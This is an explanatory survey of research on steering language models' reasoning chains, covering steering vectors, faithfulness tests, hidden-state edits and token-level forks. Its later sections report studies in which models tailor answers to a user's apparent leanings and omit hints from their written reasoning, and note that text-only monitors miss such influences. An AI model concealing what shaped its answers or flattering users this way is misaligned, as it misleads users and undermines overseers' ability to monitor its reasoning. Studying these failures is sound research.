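# Steering the reasoning chains of language models toward valid conclusions

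## What a reasoning chain is and where it can be controlled

A language model is a program that continues text. It tends to do better on a problem with several parts when it first writes out intermediate steps. These steps between the question and the answer are called its reasoning chain, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain before it answers. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five models that DeepSeek had trained to reproduce R1's style of reasoning with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The R1-style models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary models averaged 14.4. Much of the difference in style was that the R1-style models more often expressed doubt and switched from one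 approach to another.

A reasoning chain of any length can go wrong, and one bad step can lead to errors in the steps after it. Steering a chain means intervening, either during training or while the model writes the chain, to improve the reasoning.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. The model's own earlier sentences therefore affect the next token, just as the question does.

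Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable token, so the same question yields the same chain each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs give different chains. Self-consistency samples several chains and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This multiplies the computation by the number of chains and does not always improve accuracy. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, tried it with three chains on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.0% on one logic test and fell from 51.4% to 47.2% on another.

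*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) shows in its simplest form how conclusions feed into later reasoning. The system draws one conclusion from a set of facts and rules, adds it to the set, and repeats. Given that Charlie is blue and that blue people are kind, it adds "Charlie is kind". Kind people are young, so it adds "Charlie is young". Charlie is also big, and people who are both big and young are quiet, so it adds "Charlie is quiet". If the first addition had been wrong, the later inferences would have started from a false statement. Ordinary reasoning chains also build on their earlier conclusions, though less tidily.

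### A valid step and an invalid one

Fang and colleagues illustrate a deduction with a bird called Tweety:

Every bird can fly. Tweety is a bird. Therefore, Tweety can fly.

In symbols, the premises are ∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x)) and bird(tweety), and the conclusion is can_fly(tweety). The step is valid, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises whether or not they are true. (The first premise is in fact false, as any penguin shows.) Now exchange the second premise and the conclusion:

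Every bird can fly. Tweety can fly. Therefore, Tweety is a bird.

This is invalid, because Tweety might be a bat. The error is easy to miss because the conclusion is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people generally believe about things named Tweety. A plausible conclusion does not make the step that led to it valid. A model that confuses plausibility with validity shows a content effect, which means that the believability of the content shifts its judgement of validity.

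Suppose the chain continues: "Birds lay eggs. Therefore, Tweety lays eggs." This step is valid, so anyone who checks it alone will pass it, even though its premise about Tweety is the unsupported conclusion of the previous step.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test in which every reasoning step can be graded. Its problems use small generated taxonomies of three kinds: true, false, and fictional, with invented categories about which a model can have no prior knowledge. In the paper's running example, the goal is to prove that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. "Every carnivore is a cat" is an invalid step because it does not follow from the premise that every cat is a carnivore. "Fae is a mammal" is valid, but Saparov and He call it misleading because nothing about mammals leads to the goal. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT were good at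 single valid steps, even with fictional taxonomies. They failed mostly when several valid steps were available and they chose a misleading one, often without returning to the correct proof. They made this mistake much less with true taxonomies. A chain can therefore fail even if every step is valid, and a method that only made steps more valid would not fix that failure.

### How far an early error travels

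In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave the standard reason for worrying about single steps, which is that one logical error can derail a much longer solution. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, a chain of t steps is free of error with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps is free of error 37% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer task.

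Both assumptions are false, and they err in opposite directions. Errors are not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, though some of that gap may arise only because errors cluster in the hard parts of a problem. In a cleaner experiment, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Reasoning models were not affected. However, accuracy here meant only that each new addition was right given the previous total, so a model could count as accurate while carrying forward a wrong total.

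Better evidence for inherited errors comes from altering the chain and checking how the answer changes. In a short example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the premises put A, B and C in that order from left to right, but a planted step puts A to the right of C. The model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, continued directly to the order C, A, B. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took conclusions that two reasoning models had reached correctly, removed the sentences that gave the answer away, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain. In half the trials they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for the other. This test is severe because a nearly complete solution with a wrong number in it is more likely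 to mislead a model than an ordinary slip in an opening line.

Errors late in the chain can also do more damage than earlier ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted wrong numbers in four-step solutions to grade-school problems. An error in the last step lowered accuracy by 51.7%, compared with 14.6% for an error in the second step. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more committed as it nears the answer. A simpler explanation is that the last step of a short calculation is more or less the answer.

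The second assumption, that models never correct themselves, was roughly true of older models but is plainly untrue of reasoning models. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, split 1,260 chains into steps and traced which steps each one drew on. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model had dropped that approach. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. Language models did the grading and most of the tracing, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if many steps were mislabelled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sensibly distinguishes chains without backtracking, where later steps inherit every error, from chains with it, where a later step can repair an earlier one. Steering a reasoning model therefore has to prevent the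 errors that the chain keeps and builds on, which are a small share of all its errors.

### Three meanings of the right path

The phrase "steering toward the right path" covers three aims. The first is valid steps. The second is a correct final answer, which most experiments measure because a program can check it. The third is acceptable conduct. A chain could use valid steps to reach a correct method for breaking into a hospital's records, and the model's developers would still want to steer it away from that.

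Chains reach correct answers through invalid steps more often than one might expect. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. The same move turns 16/62 into 1/2, when the true value is 8/31. A test that checks only the answer gives full marks for the cancelling in 16/64, and self-consistency would select the resulting answer if enough chains did the same.

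Mang and colleagues found other routes to undeserved success in a small model trained on final answers alone. It generalised from a few cases, divided by quantities that might have been zero, and sometimes simply produced the right expression after a muddle, the "miracle step" of the title. Memory probably explains part of this. Told to answer with no chain at all, the model had the right answer among its 64 likeliest guesses for 83% of the problems on which it had shown miracle steps. (Whether the written chain is faithful, that is, whether it states what in fact produced the answer, is a question in its own right.)

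Newer and larger models still use shortcuts to reach correct answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems by eleven models. The share of correct answers reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits, ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. On easy textbook problems, only 2.2% of all solutions used shortcuts. The panel of models that judged the solutions missed 39% of the cases that human experts had identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

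Their category covers more than invalid reasoning, though. In one of their cases, the model must find six consecutive primes with a given product, and it searches near the product's sixth root until it finds a match. The search settles the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation, but it doesn't use the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

Ren and colleagues also showed that steering models toward valid reasoning can lower their measured accuracy. They instructed three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to decline when they could not give a proper derivation. Under the strictest wording, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions and reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from correct answers that lacked a proper derivation,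 and the rest from a few problems the models could have solved properly.

### What goes on between two tokens

Several steering methods act inside the model, before it selects the next token. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, a few dozen in smaller models. At every layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called its hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer adds to this list, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute the probabilities for the next token. Because information from earlier tokens flows into later ones, the hidden state at the word "therefore" can reflect the whole argument up to that point.

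A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. To probe for validity, a researcher collects hidden states from steps known to be valid and steps known to be invalid, then fits one weight per entry of the hidden state so that the weighted sum is positive for valid steps and negative for invalid ones. If the probe also works on new examples, the hidden states contain information about validity, but the model may not use it.

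With sparse autoencoders, researchers find directions first and identify the properties they represent afterwards. A second, smaller network learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Because only a few are active at once, each tends to represent a single thing, such as a language, a topic or an expression of doubt. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The name is a guess, since a feature that activates on the word "therefore" may represent inference or only the word itself.

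### The basic steering vector

The commonest way to change a hidden state takes one subtraction and one addition. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives it in two lines. Collect hidden states at a chosen layer from examples that show the behaviour one wants and from examples that show the behaviour one wants to suppress. Then

v = (mean over the good examples) − (mean over the bad examples)

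h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector, h is the hidden state during generation, and α is the steering strength. The model's weights stay as they were. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2023 in which Turner and colleagues subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love". Later researchers averaged over many pairs, which gives a steadier direction.

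Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how steering works. Suppose two valid steps have the states (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two invalid steps have the states (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). If the model reaches the state (2, 3) partway through a new chain, steering with α = 0.5 adds half of this vector, (1.5, −0.5), and changes the state to (3.5, 2.5).

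A probe can score each state by subtracting the second number from the first, and classify positive scores as valid. The two valid examples both score 2, and the invalid ones score −1 and −3. Steering raises the new state's score from −1 to 1, so the probe now classifies the step as valid. The arithmetic guarantees this change, so we have to check the output to see whether the model writes a better sentence. That depends on what the remaining layers do with (3.5, 2.5). A larger α isn't necessarily better. With α = 2 the state lands at (8, 1), farther out than any example, and the later layers may produce nonsense.

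The recipe also picks up any consistent difference between the two sets of examples, not only validity. If the valid steps in the collection happen to be shorter, or to contain more connectives such as "therefore", the vector will encode shortness and connectives along with validity, and researchers cannot tell from an improvement in the answers which of these caused it.

Researchers have to settle some details that the formula leaves open. To get a vector for backtracking, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 chains, averaged the states around the backtracking ones, and subtracted the average over the whole collection. They applied it at a layer in the middle of the network, where they estimated that it changed the next-token probabilities most. Adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. *From Behavior to Mechanism*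 (2026) scales its vector to length one, adds it at every token, and uses greedy decoding, so only α can account for a difference between two outputs. Fang and colleagues measure strength as a fraction of the length of the current hidden state, so a strength of 0.1 in their experiments may change the state by a quite different amount than 0.1 in someone else's.

The recipe also assumes that a single linear direction works for every input. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect depends on the state it is added to and on the layers above, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is devoted to the resulting failures.

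### Where one can intervene

Imagine the chain about Tweety halted after "Every bird can fly. Tweety can fly. Therefore". There are five places to act.

- The hidden states: add a steering vector, which shifts the probabilities before any word appears.
- The choice of a word: leave the probabilities alone and override the pick, say by putting "but" where the model was about to write "therefore".
- The choice among candidate steps: let the model write several continuations and keep the best, with a step scorer (a model that rates partial chains) or a program for formal logic as the judge. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings, continued only the most promising, and saved up to 70% of the computation at no cost in accuracy.
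- The text itself: put a sentence into the chain ("Could anything other than a bird fly?") or an instruction into the prompt, as Ren and colleagues did.
- The weights: train the model so that it writes different chains from then on. Mang and colleagues rewarded sound derivations in training and cut miracle steps by 71%.

Anyone who can prompt a model can change the text, but only people who have the model itself can access its hidden states and weights. This is why most experiments on steering vectors use small models with public weights.

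### The tests that recur

The same few tests appear throughout this research, and they differ in how well a model can score by guessing. On a balanced set of true-or-false questions, guessing gets half right on average. Llama 3.2 3B scored exactly 50.0% on PrOntoQA before Fang and colleagues steered it, and a gain from 50% means something different from a gain at 90%.

- Syllogisms are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about categories. Of the 256 logical forms 24 are valid, and the model must say whether the conclusion follows.
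- PrOntoQA gives a small taxonomy and a true-or-false question that takes a set number of Tweety-like steps.
- ProofWriter states facts and rules in simple English, with questions up to five steps deep. In its closed-world version anything unprovable counts as false. The open-world version adds the answer "unknown".
- FOLIO, by Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, has 487 sets of premises in natural prose, each with a translation into formal logic, and conclusions to mark true, false or unknown.
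- ZebraLogic, by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, consists of 1,000 puzzles of the kind "the person who likes milk is Eric; who lives in which house?" Only a completely correct grid counts, so guessing is hopeless: three houses with three attributes already allow 216 arrangements. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% in early 2025.
- MATH-500 is the set of 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues held back from training. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, it spans seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Their best system solved 78.2% in 2023. By August 2026 the strongest models were close to the ceiling, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that reports on frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer give a score for it.

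## Whether the written chain determines the answer

Rewriting a step in a reasoning chain can change the answer only if the answer depends on that step, and sometimes it doesn't. A model can compute an answer in its hidden states and then write something that looks like a derivation. Correcting that text would not change the answer.

Researchers test whether the answer depends on the written chain by editing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Faithfulness is a separate question. For example, a hint in the prompt may lead a model to write a skewed derivation that never mentions the hint. That derivation is unfaithful, but the answer may still depend on it, in which case editing it would change the answer.

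### Cutting and altering the chain

In the simplest test, a researcher stops the chain after some sentence, appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer. If this matches the answer the model gives after the full chain, the remaining sentences were unnecessary.

Another test alters a step in the chain. For example, if the chain contains 16 − 3 = 13, the researcher changes the 13 to a 7, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the final answer is wrong, the model probably relied on the 7. If the answer is right, the model either corrected the 7 in the written chain or ignored it and worked from the question, which is still in its input.

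The effect of deleting a step depends on what remains in the chain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing one step while leaving all the others in place seldom had a meaningful effect. Chains repeat results, so a model can recover a lost one from another sentence.

Renee Jia and Di Mu ran the deletion version on a large scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They used only chains that had originally led to correct answers and counted how often the model went wrong after the altered step.

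| Model | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The two ordinary models followed the altered step more often on harder tests. On grade-school problems, Gemma usually continued as if the right number were still there. When Jia and Mu planted the same kind of error, a wrong number, in hard multistep arithmetic, Gemma went wrong 64.5% of the time, so the kind of error does not explain the difference. It hardly mattered whether the planted number was off by one or was more than double the true value.

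The figures for the hardest test are probably too high because the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong. Two people checked a random sample and put Gemma's rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The order of the three tests stayed the same. Early errors did more damage than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%), whereas late errors did more damage in the four-step solutions of *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. In a longer chain, more steps can build on an early error.

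Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the first test to find when a reasoning model settles on its answer. They stopped each chain after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in the answer it gave at that point. The sentence that raised this confidence most marks what they call the commitment boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from no firm answer to its final one. That sentence came 43–68% of the way through the chain for gpt-oss-20b and only 13–23% for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

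They then corrupted numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when 20% of the numbers before the boundary were wrong, and in 95% when 20% of the numbers after it were wrong. In many of the later sentences, the model expresses doubt or announces a check, but these sentences rarely change the answer. Stopping at the boundary shortened the chain by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

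Scalena and colleagues say that everything after the boundary has little or no effect, which is slightly too strong. When they corrupted half of the numbers after that point, 28% of the answers changed. False statements at that stage can therefore still change the answer, even though true ones add little. The study also excluded problems that the model could already solve without a chain, so its results cover only cases in which the chain was of some use.

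Another drawback of testing a chain by cutting it is that this removes information as well as reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) points out that an answer may change simply because the model has lost a fact it needed. This matters when developers use the test as a training reward. Models rewarded for answers that changed under cutting learned to write less informative chains. Under two such rewards, 27% and 30% of the chains explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74% under the paper's own method.

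### Resampling from a sentence

A plan can decide the outcome of a chain and still have no effect on a forced answer, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the plan calls for. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish. They took a sentence S from a chain and generated 100 continuations that included it. Then they went back to the point just before S and generated another 100, in which the model was free to write something else. They discarded those in which the replacement, T, meant much the same as S, and compared the final answers:

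importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the final answer with S and A′ the final answer without it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the final answer is 19 in 90% of the continuations with S and 40% of those without it, and 20 in the rest. The importance of S is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

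Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so fully analyzing an average chain takes more than 14,000 continuations.

Different sentences mattered in the two tests. Forced answers changed most after calculations, which made up about a third of all sentences. In the resampling test, the most important sentences stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked. Once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the same calculation even if the sentences in between change.

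One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that end in the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model switches to converting the number to decimal. The model then finds that the number is 419,430 and needs 19 bits, identifies the conflict with its earlier 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and explains the discrepancy by the leading zero. The forced-answer test missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

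Bogdan and colleagues also checked their map of the chain by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how much the later sentences changed. Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. The resulting map agreed with the first in 19 of the 20 chains, though weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

The evidence comes from twenty chains by one model, on problems picked because the outcome was in doubt. Turning points are probably more common there than in problems a model nearly always gets right. A model may also return to an idea by another route after losing the sentence that first stated it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is. (Experiments that replace a single word apply the same idea on a smaller scale.)

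### The Dallas experiment

Models also take steps they never write down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The model wrote neither step, and it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

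The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's computation with 30 million features, similar to sparse autoencoder features, and traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model toward naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both fed into features that favour the word "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that bypassed the Texas step, so the model used both routes at once.

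Because the map describes the imitation and Claude itself might work differently, the researchers intervened on Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and Claude named another state's capital. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude produced a word that was not a capital.

Suppressing features shows only that the model needs them, so the decisive experiment replaced the middle step. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of the substituted state, whereas a crude disturbance might have produced any wrong answer. The prompt still mentioned only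 Dallas, so the answer must have passed through an internal representation of the state.

Such swaps also worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. The experiment shows that unwritten steps exist and that researchers can edit them, but not how much of a long reasoning chain depends on such steps.

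Longer chains also show signs of reasoning that the model does not write down. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models often write a mistake in a multi-step maths problem and then continue from the correct value without mentioning the correction. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that the hidden states of reasoning models change more from token to token in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, chiefly in mathematics and science. This is only a correlation, and in some of their comparisons chain length predicted correctness about as well.

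### Moving hidden states between runs

If hidden states carry the reasoning, a hidden state from a written chain should be usable in a run that has no chain. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tried this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using the 1,319 grade-school problems of the GSM8K test. They had the model solve each problem step by step and saved its hidden state at every token. Then they gave it the same problem with an instruction to state only the final number. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of that prompt with a saved one from the same layer, and let the model continue.

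Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, but 8.7% in the second run when no saved state was transferred. When saved states were transferred, 99.5% of the problems had at least one that led to the right answer, including nearly all of the problems that the written chain had got wrong.

That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because Mehrafarin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of hundreds or thousands of attempts succeeded. They tried every token of the chain at about half of the model's layers, and identifying the successful attempt would require already knowing the answer. A single transfer worked 18–33% of the time, depending on the layer. The best fixed choice of position and layer, an early one, solved up to 80% of the problems, still slightly worse than letting the model write its chain.

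It is also unclear what the transferred state contains. In one problem, a plane covers 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the model must find how many more hours it needs to fly another 2,000 miles. The original chain correctly reached 5 and then subtracted 3 for no good reason. When the researchers transferred the state at the early word "Rate", the model wrote out the speed, divided, and stopped at 5. Because that state came from before the mistake, the transfer in effect gave the model a second attempt, and the result is not evidence that the model encoded the right answer while writing the wrong one.

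Most of the success seems to come from such second attempts. When a transfer led the model to write out full steps, despite the instruction not to, it got the right answer 62.5% of the time. When it produced only a number, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly better than with no transfer. Random vectors of the same length reproduced only 20.7% of the successes, so the content of the state matters. But the state might only carry a general push to write out steps. States taken from a different problem's chain would be a better control, because they would supply the same push without information about the problem being solved.

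A few states seem to carry the answer itself. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens of output, which leaves no room for a new derivation, states from late in the chain worked best, although solving many problems this way required a search over at least 50 positions and layers. Mehrafarin and colleagues give good evidence that early hidden states hold the beginnings of a solution and that the model still needs to write to finish it.

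### Reasoning without words

Some developers train models to reason without writing out the steps. In a method called CoConut, the model feeds its last-layer hidden state back in as the next input without turning it into a token. After several rounds, it writes the answer. A related method, CODI, trains a model to compress a written chain into a few such vectors. These methods leave no written reasoning to edit, so steering the reasoning requires changing the vectors.

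Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, steered the latent reasoning vectors of three models of up to 8 billion parameters, for example by pushing them toward the states of corresponding written steps or toward states associated with an answer. Accuracy rose in every comparison, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. On a test the size of GSM8K, chance alone can shift a score near 50% by about 1.4 points, so any one of these gains could be noise, though it is less likely that all of them are.

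Chang and colleagues' own tests make it hard to accept their conclusion that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers, and replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting a written chain from another problem changed 95%.

Reasoning without a written chain also lowers accuracy. Before any steering, Llama 3.1 8B solved 60.7% of GSM8K with CODI, compared with 84.6% with a written chain in the experiments of Mehrafarin and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in training and prompts, but a steering gain of about a point closes little of that gap.

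### What chains leave out

Even a chain that determines the answer can omit something that influenced that answer. In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain mentions the professor. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. People still quote these figures, but both models are now old.

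*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve reasoning models with public weights and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as a leaked answer key (79.4%), and least often acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5%). Model size made little difference.

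This is not good evidence of a steep improvement since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Even within his study, a second method of classifying the same chains raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also cites other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

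The most recent broad measurement, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026), uses evidence of the user's leanings, a more realistic kind of influence. The researchers gave this evidence to fifteen models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, along with questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence was either a summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as it would for an AI agent that looks things up. The researchers counted how often an answer took the user's side while the chain recorded no decision to tailor it.

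All fifteen models did this more often when the evidence came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. They nearly always did it more often when they had to infer the leaning from raw material. Because each question had only two sides, some answers probably matched the user's by chance. That would inflate the totals but would not obviously explain the differences, since the evidence was worded identically in the message and the tool output.

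Instructing models to state how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in openness between evidence from tools and evidence in the user's message in seven models, but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the chains became less open about evidence in the user's message.

Omissions also occur without planted evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and that write a chain supporting each answer.

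### Where each kind of edit should work

Text edits are most promising when the problem is hard for the model and it has not yet settled on an answer. The best sentences to edit are those that set or reconsider a plan, since the calculations tend to follow from them. Models are unlikely to notice an edit and resist it for that reason. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models were only slightly able to detect edits, and were no better at detecting them in their own chains than in those of other models.

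Jia and Mu's experiments probably understate how far good text can steer a reasoning model. The one they tested seldom followed an altered step, but the altered steps were false. Someone steering a chain would normally insert true steps, and the model may well follow such corrections.

When the model doesn't write down the step that decides its answer, as in the Dallas sentence, editing the chain cannot change that step, but editing the hidden states can. Similarly, a monitor that reads only the text cannot detect an influence that the chain omits, so developers have to look for it in the hidden states or remove it from the prompt. However, hidden-state edits do not always work where text edits fail. Jia and Mu could predict from Gemma's hidden states, better than chance, whether it would ignore an altered step or follow it. Yet adding the corresponding direction to those states did not change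 the model's behaviour at any strength they tried. A combination of eight directions changed its behaviour in only 14 of 57 cases where it had followed the error. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded in replacing one specific piece of content, a US state, with another, which may be easier than changing a general habit of relying on the chain.

Hidden-state edits can also work by changing what the model writes next. In *VERS* (2026), one system describes a hidden state in words, the researchers edit the description to express doubt, and a second system converts both versions back into hidden states. Adding the difference between these two states at the end of an ordinary paragraph raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. The extra doubt can improve the answer if it comes before the commitment boundary,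 when the model may still try a different approach. After that point, the model usually rechecks its work and keeps the answer it already had.

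## Intervening at the words where a chain forks

The smallest edit to a reasoning chain is to change one word. In resampling experiments, plans and expressions of doubt decided the outcome more often than calculations did. These sentences often open with a word such as "so", "but" or "wait", which largely determines the kind of sentence that follows. If the model gives several of these words similar probabilities, choosing one for it might steer the chain with little computation.

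### Entropy and forks

Entropy measures how unsure a model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 when the model is completely certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. Suppose the model has written "16 − 3 =" and gives "13" a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01. The entropy is 0.06. At the start of the next sentence, it gives "So" 0.4, "But" 0.3, "Wait" 0.2 and "Therefore" 0.1, and the entropy is 1.28.

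At most positions in a chain, the model has little uncertainty about the next token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half had an entropy, a measure of this uncertainty, below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The most uncertain tokens included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The most certain were word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

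Wang and colleagues tested whether the uncertain positions matter more by varying the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more random as it rises. Lowering it only at the most uncertain fifth of tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the rest. They also trained models by reinforcement learning on that fifth alone, which matched ordinary training for an 8-billion-parameter model and beat it by 11 points on the 2025 AIME for a 32-billion-parameter model.

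A more direct test is to change a token and see where the chain ends up. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, trying the likely alternatives at every position and completing the text many times from each. On one question, the most common answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the 34th token, after which it was almost always Mia Sara. The decisive word need not be a connective. Some forks were at content words, and others were at punctuation marks or at a choice between "that" and "who". *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) gives "owed" as an example of a word that leads a solution to a wrong answer.

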